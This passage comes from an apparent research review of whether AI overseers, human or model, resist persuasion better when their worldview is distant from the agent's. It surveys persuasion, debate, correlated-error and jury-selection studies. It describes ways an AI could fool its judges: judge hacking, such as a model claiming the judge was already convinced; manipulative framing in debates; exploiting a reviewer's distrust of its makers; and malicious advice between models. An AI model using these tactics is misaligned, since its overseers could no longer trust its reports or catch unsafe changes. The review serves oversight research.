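But these comparisons combine people who talked to the AI with people who only read the cards. Suppose 40% of people in one country and 30% in another change their minds after reading the cards, and talking to the AI adds 10 percentage points in both. The countries' combined results would differ even though the AI had the same effect in each. The Indian participants also saw different policies and investments. So the study shows that people in the three countries responded differently to the tasks, but not that the AI was less persuasive in any of them.

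It also found that in the policy and health tasks, Indian participants were less likely than others to become more convinced of their initial view, but more likely to take a practical step, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. So a group that looks resistant in an opinion survey may still be more likely to act, which matters for oversight because giving approval is an action.

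The subject of the conversation had a clearer effect. The table shows how many of the people who started on the other side switched to the side that the cards or the AI favoured. The AI figures are for conversations without instructions to use manipulative tactics.

| Subject | Switched after reading cards | Switched after talking to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Investments | 35% | 62% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% |
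| Health supplements | 46% | 41% |

The AI was far more persuasive than the cards on investments, but on health supplements the difference was small and could be due to chance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety restrictions made it repetitive on health, and that the health cards were unusually convincing. These differences are a reason to test an AI system on the kind of decision its overseers will make, because a reviewer who resists it on one subject may not resist it on another.

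Religion is harder to assess. Belief in God was one of the traits in Lin and colleagues' search, and it didn't come first in Canada or Poland. It is also a crude measure, since it groups Polish Catholics with Canadian Sikhs. There is little evidence that devout reviewers would resist an AI system better.

### How far do these results apply to overseers?

Nearly all the participants were paid volunteers who gave their opinion in a single sitting. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the typical participant wrote 68 words, while the AI wrote more than 600. Participants had no responsibility for the outcome and little reason to check what the AI told them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the change in opinion remained after a month, and Walter also found an effect after a month. But nobody talked to the same system every day during that month, as a reviewer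 might.

A trained reviewer could also check claims that a volunteer would have to take on trust. In Hackenburg and colleagues' most persuasive set-up, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. A reviewer who knows the logging system might notice several false claims about it, whatever her age or party. But she might also be tired, or trust the agent because it had been right many times before. The experiments don't show which of these factors would matter more.

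The DeepMind study came closest to testing decisions with consequences, because participants believed they were giving up real money. In the policy task, about 15% of people who had talked to the AI donated part of their bonus, compared with 12% of those who had read the cards, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI had a much clearer effect on their opinions, so opinion studies may overstate how often a persuader would get an overseer to act. However, the sums were only a few dollars, and a reviewer's job often consists of approving things.

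### Could a company choose overseers this way?

No difference between groups is both large and well established. In the elections Lin and colleagues studied, the differences between left and right are too small to matter. The left-right difference in Chen and colleagues' experiment is large, but it could be due to the models or the issues. Older people and people who distrust AI may be somewhat harder to persuade, but the evidence comes mostly from exploratory analyses.

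A real difference between group averages can be a poor guide to individuals. Suppose an AI system moves one group by 10 points on average and another by 7, with a standard deviation of 15 points within each group. If a company picked one person at random from each group, the person from the more resistant group would be the one who moved less only about 56% of the time. With a gap of 9 points, similar to the one between strong opponents and supporters in Massachusetts, this would rise to about 66%. The spread of 15 points is invented, and a smaller one would make group membership more informative. But a company could learn much more by testing each candidate's discernment against the AI itself.

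## Do overseers who start out sceptical judge AI output better, or only approve less of it?

An overseer can err by approving unsafe proposals or by blocking sound ones. Suppose an agent submits 80 sound proposals and 20 unsafe ones. A trusting overseer approves 90% of the sound proposals and 40% of the unsafe ones, while a distant overseer approves 60% of the sound proposals and 15% of the unsafe ones. These rates are illustrative.

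| Overseer | Sound: approved | Sound: blocked | Unsafe: approved | Unsafe: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 72 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Distant | 48 | 32 | 3 | 17 |

The distant overseer approves five fewer unsafe proposals than the trusting overseer but blocks 24 more sound ones. A company that counted only unsafe approvals would rate her far higher. Counting correct decisions would favour the trusting overseer by 84 to 65, but someone who approved everything unread would score 80. Neither count measures how well an overseer can tell sound proposals from unsafe ones.

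### Separating discernment from strictness

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, separates a person's discernment from their strictness. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, apply it to judgements about news. Accepting a true item is a hit, and accepting a false one is a false alarm. The standard measure of discernment, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is

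d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

Suppose an overseer forms an impression of how safe each proposal is. Sound proposals usually seem safer to her than unsafe ones, but not always. Suppose also that her impressions of sound proposals form one bell curve, and her impressions of unsafe proposals form another of the same width. She approves every proposal that seems safer than some threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d′. If d′ is 0, she can't tell sound proposals from unsafe ones.

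The trusting overseer approves 90% of sound proposals, so her threshold is 1.28 standard deviations below the centre of the sound curve, because 90% of a bell curve lies above that point. She approves 40% of unsafe proposals, which puts the same threshold 0.25 standard deviations above the centre of the unsafe curve. The centres are therefore 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53 standard deviations apart. For the distant overseer, the same steps give 0.25 + 1.04 = 1.29. She is much stricter than the trusting overseer but slightly worse at telling sound proposals from unsafe ones.

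If the trusting overseer raised her threshold until she approved only 15% of unsafe proposals, she would still approve 55 of the 80 sound ones (69%), compared with the distant overseer's 48. The company would be equally protected from unsafe proposals and would lose seven fewer sound ones.

The distant overseer can still be the better choice if the company can't make the trusting one stricter. Choosing her prevents five unsafe approvals but leads to 24 more refusals of sound proposals, so she is the better choice if an unsafe approval does more than 4.8 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. Approving a proposal that could destroy a company's backups would easily do that much harm. But if only one proposal in 100 were unsafe, an unsafe approval would have to do about 119 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. Wrongful refusals are also easy to overlook, and a panel that needs every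 member's approval can produce even more of them.

A simpler measure is the approval rate for sound proposals minus the rate for unsafe ones, but it depends partly on how strict the overseer is. For the trusting overseer, the difference is 50 percentage points at her usual threshold. It would be 54 points if she approved 15% of unsafe proposals and 28 points if she approved 2%, although her discernment would be the same each time. Higham, of the University of Southampton, warns of a similar problem in misinformation research, where researchers often compare people's average ratings of true and false items.

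A misleading argument makes an unsafe proposal look sounder, which moves the unsafe curve towards the sound one and lowers d′. If the single-overseer claim is right and a distant worldview protects an overseer from such arguments, her d′ should fall less than other people's when the AI is allowed to argue. If distance only makes her stricter, she should approve less, but her d′ should fall as much as theirs.

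### How people judge unwelcome news

The largest body of evidence on this distinction comes from experiments in which people judge whether news is true. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined results from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People were considerably more sceptical of news that went against their politics, but there was no evidence that they were better or worse at telling true news from false.

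Hubeny and colleagues showed 80 political headlines, half of them true, to 274 American Democrats and Republicans. On average, participants accepted 46% of the true headlines and 28% of the false ones, and they set a higher threshold for accepting headlines that favoured the other party. Suppose someone with average scores could tell true from false equally well for both parties' headlines. She would accept about 58% of true headlines and 38% of false ones that favoured her own party, but only 33% and 17% of those that favoured the other. She would accept less than half as many false headlines when they favoured the other party, but only because she was less willing to accept any headline that favoured it.

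Some evidence suggests that disagreement can even make people less discerning. In a representative Hungarian sample, *Hungarian, lazy, and biased* found that readers rated real and fake headlines further apart when the headlines suited their politics. The difference was small and depends on the comparison of average ratings that Higham warns about.

Some personal traits did predict discernment. In Hubeny and colleagues' headline experiment, and in a second one about COVID-19 vaccines, people were better at telling true statements from false ones if they did well on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, or if they said they considered evidence against their own views. People inclined to suspect conspiracies were worse at it, so a generally suspicious reviewer may be a poor choice. The correlations with the two helpful traits were only about 0.3 for political headlines, but a company could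 test for those traits without asking about politics.

A headline doesn't argue back, so these experiments are better evidence about people's thresholds than about their resistance to a persuader.

### Does training make people more discerning?

A company could also try to train its reviewers with "inoculation" exercises, which psychologists developed to teach people to recognise misleading techniques. In one, the Bad News Game, players pretend to spread fake news. Early experiments found that players trusted misleading posts less afterwards, but this would also happen if the game had made them suspicious of everything.

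*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* describes a signal detection reanalysis of five experiments. In the reanalysis, the exercises had made people more likely to call any item false, without improving their discernment. The paper also reports new data with the same pattern. One of the original experiments included three true tweets, but its published results omitted them.

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* by reanalysing 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that games and videos consistently improved discernment without making people more sceptical overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, describes the reanalysis as a counter-attack by supporters of inoculation, based on their own experiments. The reply rests on far more data than the criticism and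 makes a real benefit more likely than not. Still, a company that trained reviewers to spot an agent's tricks would need to check whether they had also started refusing its sound proposals.

### One adviser or two

In AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their overseers. The method relies on the idea that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

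Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They usually assign the consultant the right answer in half the sessions, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested both formats on people with opposing views about COVID-19. They selected 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates to judge whether factual claims about the disease were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants over three rounds, and the researchers analysed 448 sessions of each format. The table shows how often judges were right before and after the sessions.

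| Judges | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64% | 71% | 63% | 56% |
| Sceptical | 62% | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| All | 63% | 70% | 61% | 60% |

Debate raised accuracy by seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. A lone consultant lowered it by seven points among mainstream judges and raised it by five among sceptics. Mainstream judges were 15 points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. Among sceptics, the difference was about five points and could be due to chance.

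The sceptics are the closest here to distant overseers, since GPT-4o presumably gives mainstream answers about COVID-19 by default. According to rates calculated from the published figures, mainstream judges accepted 86% of the right answers a consultant argued for and 71% of the wrong ones, while sceptics accepted 82% and 53%. That gives a d′ of about 0.5 for mainstream judges and 0.8 for sceptics. The sceptics rejected many more wrong answers but only slightly more right ones, as the single-overseer claim predicts.

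This result supports the claim only weakly. The difference in accuracy between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.11), and the sceptics may have differed from the mainstream judges in ways unrelated to their views on COVID-19. The consultants also argued for whichever answer they were given, so the sceptics weren't resisting an AI system that was pursuing its own aims.

Position distance can be separated from general scepticism by comparing judges who initially disagreed with the consultant's answer with those who agreed.

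| Judge's first answer | Accepted right consultants | Accepted wrong consultants | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the consultant's | 90% | 81% | 0.38 |
| Opposite to the consultant's | 75% | 51% | 0.65 |

Judges who disagreed at first had a much higher threshold for accepting the consultant's answer. They may also have been better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but with so few sessions the difference in d′ could easily be due to chance. Mainstream judges certainly did poorly when they agreed at first. They accepted the consultant's answer 91% of the time, whether it was right or wrong.

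Even so, disagreement protected judges only weakly. In 140 sessions, a judge who started with the right answer faced a consultant arguing for the wrong one, and in 71 of them the judge switched. A reviewer who correctly thinks a logging rule is necessary might change her mind after three rounds with a persuasive agent.

### When the judge expects the AI to be right

A consultant that is wrong half the time is a harsh test, because most AI systems that companies use are right far more often. Reviewers know this, which may make them too willing to agree. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time" and gave them answers that were right three times out of four.

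In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions on medicine, contract law, the law of evidence and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. All of them could question the model freely, and half first read arguments it had written for both possible answers. That half answered correctly 73% of the time and the others 69%, but the researchers found no significant overall benefit from the opposing arguments. Neither group did better than the model alone, which was right 75% of the time.

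Recchia and colleagues found that the opposing arguments helped when the model was wrong, and they found no matching loss when it was right. That would mean overseers got better at telling right output from wrong. However, this result came from an exploratory analysis, and their planned test for this kind of improvement found no significant effect.

Their second experiment gave people far more opportunity to check. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half also received a list of questions, written by the same model, to guide their research. The list didn't help. People with it were right 73% of the time, and people without it 74%.

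Doing research also made people more confident in the model's answer, even when the answer was wrong. Offering some participants $15 for each right answer didn't remove the problem. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have treated evidence for any of the model's claims as support for its conclusion. In the same way, a reviewer might confirm the agent's claim that the logging rule slows the system down, and become more confident that removing the rule is safe.

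Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer. They were right 73% of the time on average, but two of them scored higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment. With only ten people, this may be luck.

The experiment gave people a reason to trust the model but didn't compare overseers whose worldviews were close to the model's with those whose worldviews were distant from it. Recchia and colleagues say the ideal judge has no prior leaning and doesn't know which answer the model favours. A company could get closer to this by asking a reviewer to assess a change before she reads the agent's recommendation. That would counter her willingness to agree without requiring her to be hostile to the agent.

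### Measuring beliefs before the debate

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues examined how debate affects people who start with mistaken beliefs. Some of these researchers had earlier found that models often choose the side a judge favours. In this study, the team assigned the sides and didn't tell the debaters what the judges believed.

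The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics. A participant might believe, for example, that nobody has built an aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. She would then choose between two statements about the 1970s: that the US government banned supersonic passenger flights, which is true, and that it only funded early research and then lost interest. She would choose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model.

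The researchers measured beliefs first because a judge who is right after a debate may have already known the answer. They also aimed for roughly equal numbers of people with correct and mistaken views on each topic. This let them count how often a debate corrected a mistaken view and how often it led someone to abandon a correct one.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 judges who read a debate about the question they had already answered. Without the first measurement, 57.6% would look barely better than guessing. Because these judges started below 50%, random changes of mind would also have raised their score, but probably not by as much. Of the 23 who changed their answer, 19 switched to the right one, compared with about 14 expected if they had changed at random.

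The 80 people who talked to a single consultant went from 51.3% accuracy to 48.8%, which could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100, a bigger increase than after debate. The next table divides the judges by whether they started with a correct view of the general topic.

| Starting view of the topic | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
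|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 70% | 60% | 58% |
| Mistaken | 20% | 44% | 38% | 34% |

People with a mistaken view gained most from debate, but they were still wrong more than half the time. Each group had fewer than 50 people, and none of the four changes was statistically significant by itself. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, mainstream and sceptical judges were about equally accurate both before and after debates. A distant overseer may still be wrong after hearing both sides if their unusual beliefs include a mistake about the system under review.

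Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they learned from a debate to a different question on the same topic. A separate group's accuracy was 50.6% before a debate and 58.4% on a new question afterwards. The final score wasn't significantly better than chance, so the experiment doesn't show that debate corrects a person's wider beliefs.

### Winning over the judge without being right

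Because both formats depend on the judge, an AI system can exploit them through judge hacking, which means winning a judge's approval by exploiting flaws in their judgement instead of by being right. Companies could accidentally encourage this if they train models to win approval, since training will reward whatever persuades the judge. Voudouris and colleagues list biased and context-sensitive judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI.

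*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF (2026)* describes models that learned such tricks while training with an AI judge. For example, a model that argued without an opponent learned to write that the judge was already convinced. An extra turn for rebuttal partly made up for a weaker judge.

Debate doesn't remove the problem for human judges either. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that manipulative presentation moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it.

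An overseer whose worldview is far from an AI's also has flaws it could exploit, and some of them may be easy to predict. An agent that knows its overseer distrusts its makers could present a harmful change as something the makers would hate. If the overseer approved the change for that reason, the distrust would have helped the agent.

### A different judge or a second argument?

Disagreement mostly made people stricter. They accepted fewer headlines from the other party and fewer answers that contradicted their own. The evidence that disagreement also made them more discerning comes mainly from the sceptics in Rahman and colleagues' study, and chance could explain that result.

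The same experiment allows a rough comparison between choosing sceptical judges and having judges hear a debate, either of which a company might do. When judges heard one consultant, sceptics finished eight points more accurate than mainstream judges. Giving mainstream judges a debate instead made them 15 points more accurate, and then it hardly mattered whose views the judges shared. Hearing both sides therefore improved accuracy more than choosing a different judge did, but it also meant producing and reading twice as many arguments.

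Opposing arguments may help less in ordinary use. In the debate experiments, a lone consultant was wrong about half the time, so an opponent had many errors to expose. Recchia and colleagues' model was right three times out of four, and opposing arguments had no clear overall benefit. A company might therefore save them for requests where a wrong approval would do serious damage. For example, a second model could argue for keeping the logging rule before anyone switched it off, whether the reviewer was Dana or her liberal colleague.

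## Does distance help when the overseer is another AI?

The software company might replace the human reviewer with a second AI model, which could check the agent's requests cheaply and at any hour. The company would then have to decide how different that model should be from the agent. This question is easier to study with models than with people, because researchers regularly give models ten thousand identical questions to see how differently they reason, which nobody can do with two human reviewers.

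Studies of AI overseers mostly compare the models' mistakes rather than their values. An overseer that would make the same mistake as the agent is unlikely to catch it, even if the two models give opposite answers about gun control.

### Measuring how alike two models are

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compares models by their answers to multiple-choice questions. Counting how often two models agree gives a misleading measure of their similarity, because accurate models agree mostly because both are right.

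Suppose two models each answer eight out of ten questions correctly, and each question has four options. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and they would pick the same wrong option another 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3). Chance alone would make them agree on 65.3% of questions. Goel and colleagues' measure of similarity is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

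It equals 1 if all the answers are identical and 0 if the models agree only as often as chance predicts. In the table, every model has the same accuracy.

| The two models' mistakes | Same answer | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Same two questions, same wrong answers | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| Same two questions, different wrong answers | 8 of 10 | 0.42 |
| One identical mistake, and one separate mistake each | 8 of 10 | 0.42 |
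| Four different questions | 6 of 10 | −0.15 |

The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also reflects how close a model came to choosing a different answer.

### Judges favour models like themselves

Goel and colleagues then had nine models mark written answers to difficult exam questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Some of the higher marks were deserved, since capable models resemble each other and also answer well. But when the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

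For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% versus 41%).

Shared mistakes can produce this result without any favouritism, because a judge with no answer key will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and underrated more accurate ones, since a judge can't recognise a right answer to a question it gets wrong. An overseer with this flaw would approve some of the agent's errors and reject some of its best proposals.

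Goel and colleagues found a correlation. To show that similarity causes the higher marks, researchers would have to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable, and nobody has solved that problem yet.

Models also favour their own writing. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every model judging a set of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges were mostly responding to the text itself.

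*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar preference among models that never judged their own answers. The study used four families of models, each a series of related models from one developer. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from judges in that family than from other judges. Text from the same family was more predictable to the judge, and adjusting for this shrank the estimated effect by 61%. The judges also changed their choice in 55% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

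### Different companies, similar mistakes

Using an overseer from another company may not add much distance, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that, among 71 models, when two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a separate set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer almost every time both were wrong.

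More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend when they sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each one only with models of similar accuracy from other developers.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which answer was better in each of 400 pairs. They were right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

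Choosing an AI overseer with different politics may not make it safer. Grok is the usual outlier in political tests, and later versions of Grok and GPT chose candidates from opposing parties in Convovo's election test. Yet the errors of the three models in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were more alike than those of three of Google's Gemini models, which had an average correlation of 0.42. The experiment's questions weren't mainly political, but an overseer also has to judge requests that aren't political, such as one about logging.

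Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between the errors of leading models and those of five small models that anyone can download, with an average correlation of only 0.07. By this measure, a small model is the more distant overseer. But the small models were right only 66% of the time, so a small overseer would often disagree with the agent because the overseer itself was wrong. Like the strict human overseer, it could stop more bad requests by refusing more of everything.

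A human overseer may be less likely than another AI to share an AI's mistakes. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions, while earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The people and the models answered different questions, so the comparison is rough.

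### A different developer

A company can make its overseer differ from the agent by choosing a model from another developer or one with different training data, or by telling a model to play a different character. Using another developer's model is the easiest of these to study.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 models from nine developers on a mixture of standard questions and on a harder set. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 downloadable models on true and false claims. It examined the models' written answers and used simple classifiers, trained on each model's internal activity, to detect whether the model treated a claim as true. Its figures in the table below come from the classifiers. The table compares average error correlations within and between developers or model families. The studies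 used different tasks, so only the figures within each row are comparable.

| Study | Same developer or family | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, standard questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Errors are usually somewhat less correlated between models from different developers, but most of the correlation remains. However, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between related and unrelated small models on estimation questions.

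Gorbett and colleagues found the largest reduction in correlation, but it hardly changed how often two models accepted the same false claim. This happened for 9.8% of false claims for models from the same family and 8.9% for models from different families. With another type of classifier, the rate was slightly higher for models from different families. This rate depends on each model's accuracy as well as on how much their errors overlap, and accuracy varied a great deal between models. A company that chose a less accurate overseer because it came from another company could easily end up worse off.

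### Different training data

The effect of training data is harder to isolate, because developers rarely publish their data and models from different companies differ in many other ways. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) reports a small controlled experiment in which researchers trained a Qwen model on 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 carrying out tasks. On one measure of how models use tools, the Qwen model's similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to an unrelated model, DeepSeek R1, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. On a second measure, its similarity to both models rose, which is little evidence that it was copying Claude in particular.

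Training a model on another model's output can therefore make the two behave more alike, even if different companies built them. If developers often do this, a company could buy an overseer from a competitor of the agent's maker and still get one trained on the output of models related to the agent. But the experiment measured behaviour, and didn't show that the two models' mistakes became more alike.

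Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that the inputs small models fail on depend much more on the individual training run than on the choice of training data. So there is some evidence that training data matters, but little reason to think that different data alone would give an overseer very different weaknesses.

### A different persona

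The cheapest option is to prompt a copy of the agent to play a character, or persona. The company could tell the copy that it is a conservative network engineer from Ohio who distrusts AI, to get something like Dana without hiring her.

*SLMJury* (2026) tested how personas affect small models that judge whether solutions to problems are correct. A lenient persona reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by about 10 percentage points, because the model began to accept wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. A strict persona reduced Phi-4-mini's accuracy by about 12 points when the model could reason at length, because it began to reject correct solutions. The personas had almost no effect on the best judges, and Qwen3-14B's accuracy varied by less than a tenth of a point across six personas.

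In debates between small models, *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found that giving each debater a different persona made the group less accurate than giving them none. The personas themselves caused the loss, and groups with the most varied personas lost the least accuracy.

Personas also differ from each other less than their descriptions suggest. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) found that none of the models tested could produce a set of personas as varied as real people, and that creating more personas with the same model didn't help. Longer descriptions don't seem to help either, since *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that adding detail made personas less distinct.

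None of these results directly measures whether two personas make different mistakes. The closest evidence comes from Hossain and colleagues, who gave the same models two different sets of judging instructions. Errors were at least as similar across the two sets as within one. A persona changes more than judging instructions do, but the underlying model is still the same.

### Different opinions or different habits?

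Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found that differences in how models put their text together do predict fewer shared mistakes. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how well pairs of answers compressed together, as in a zip file. Answers built from similar sequences compress well together. They adjusted for length and character frequency so that the measure reflected how the models put their text together. They also measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

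Models that structured their text differently were less likely to choose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated tests, though the relationship was modest. When five models voted, groups chosen for differences in structure gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups. Differences in meaning predicted little or no reduction in shared mistakes by themselves, and none once the researchers held differences in structure constant.

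Meaning is the closest thing here to worldview, since two models with different opinions should write answers with different meanings. The result suggests that a company could pick an overseer that expresses very different views from the agent's and still get one with the same weaknesses. However, the open-ended prompts weren't designed to bring out political or moral differences, and the models' answers were fairly similar in meaning.

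### Models persuading models

The judged models discussed so far have not tried to change the judge's mind. An agent that wants approval can do so, and it may begin by being friendly. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) tested whether friendliness aids persuasion among GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*. Before one model tried to persuade another, the researchers had the two exchange small talk, inserted a prewritten friendly conversation, or told the second model that the two had a long-standing relationship. All these methods made the models easier to persuade with the same arguments.

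The persuader and the listener were always copies of the same model, so the experiment can't show whether a more distant model would have resisted better. It does show that the perceived relationship matters even when the underlying models are identical. How much a model said it trusted the other was a poor guide to how easily the other could persuade it, and the two sometimes moved in opposite directions. A company can prevent small talk more easily with a model than with Dana, by starting a new conversation for each request.

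Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tried to argue six models out of correct answers about general facts, medicine and hate speech. GPT-4o wrote all the persuasive messages. In one condition, a note presented the persuader as "one of us". The table shows how often the models kept their correct answers through four rounds of persuasion, averaged across the three subjects.

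| Model | Ordinary messages | Messages from "one of us" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49% | 44% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 18% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4% | 4% |

When the persuader claimed to belong to the same group as the model it was addressing, three models became slightly easier to persuade and Mistral became much harder. Larger models weren't reliably more resistant, and asking models to state their confidence made them give in sooner. GPT-4o-mini, the closest relative of the model that wrote the messages, resisted best. The single-overseer claim predicts the opposite, but the researchers had kept only questions that GPT-4o answered confidently, which may have favoured GPT-4o-mini.

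These models are all old, but newer ones are vulnerable too. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models advice from GPT-5 while the models looked for a safe download, chose between online listings or decided which code change to accept. The models were Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. Malicious advice reduced their success rate by 41 percentage points on average, and by 26 points in the code task, which is the closest to the logging request. The study used only 24 tasks, so the figures for individual models are imprecise.

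Five of the six models came from a different developer than the adviser, but this didn't protect them. DeepSeek's model lost the most and Google's the least. OpenAI's model, the only one from the same developer as the adviser, fell in between.

When the researchers asked the models to rate the advised action before taking it, the ratings reliably separated helpful from harmful advice. The models could often tell that advice was bad but followed it anyway. The researchers then built a system that used these ratings to estimate how far to trust the adviser and decide whether to follow its advice. This restored the models' performance to roughly what it had been without advice, while keeping most of the benefit of good advice. The system made the models better at choosing which advice to follow, without replacing them with more distant ones.

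## What does jury selection show about choosing judges by background and belief?

Lawyers on each side of an American jury trial have long been able to remove some potential jurors, and they usually remove those they expect to resist their argument. A prosecutor who removes someone because of her politics or religion is relying on the single-overseer claim. A company choosing an overseer for an AI agent, by contrast, would want to keep the people the agent would remove if it could.

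### How lawyers pick a jury

A court summons local residents, and the judge and lawyers question those who turn up. The judge removes anyone who can't be impartial, which lawyers call removal for cause. In every state except Arizona, each side can then make a limited number of peremptory strikes, which remove a person without a stated reason. *The Effect of Jury Selection on Convictions by Race* (Halper and Kashner, 2024) reports that the median state allows six per side in a serious criminal case that doesn't involve the death penalty.

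Lawyers know little about potential jurors, so they often rely on group differences. *Arizona's Elimination of Peremptory Challenges* (McMurdie, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of death-penalty trials in North Carolina in which prosecutors struck 52.6% of eligible Black jurors and 25.7% of the others. Defence lawyers are more likely to strike white jurors. The Supreme Court banned strikes based on race in 1986, but a lawyer accused of making one only has to give a race-neutral reason, and courts have accepted almost any.

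Supporters of peremptory strikes argue, as Roger Allan Ford explains, that the strikes remove the extremes and leave a moderate jury open to both sides. Suppose 24 potential jurors rank from 1 (least favourable to the prosecution) to 24 (most favourable). If each side has six strikes and reads everyone correctly, the prosecution removes numbers 1 to 6 and the defence removes 19 to 24. The remaining twelve have the same average leaning as the original 24, but about half the range. Strikes that work as intended therefore produce a panel of people who think more alike, contrary to the recommendation in the panel claim.

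### How well does background predict a verdict?

Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001) reviewed 206 studies of real and mock juries in *Jury Decision Making*. They report that judges and juries agreed on the verdict in 78% of trials, which suggests that the evidence usually matters more than who hears it. This support is weaker than it looks, because if judges and juries each convicted in 70% of trials, they would agree 58% of the time by chance.

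In a later meta-analysis, Devine and Caughlin (2014) examined how well individual traits predict judgements of guilt. Demographic traits were weak predictors. Authoritarianism (roughly, deference to authority and a wish to punish people who defy it) and trust in the legal system were somewhat better predictors, but neither came close to determining a person's vote.

A trait that only weakly predicts jurors' votes is of very little use to a lawyer choosing a jury. Suppose a trait has a correlation of 0.1 with voting guilty, half the population has it, and half of all jurors vote guilty. Then 55% of jurors with the trait vote guilty, compared with 45% of those without it. If a defence lawyer used six strikes to replace jurors who have the trait with jurors who don't, a jury of twelve would have 0.6 fewer guilty votes on average. That could matter in a very close case, but not in most.

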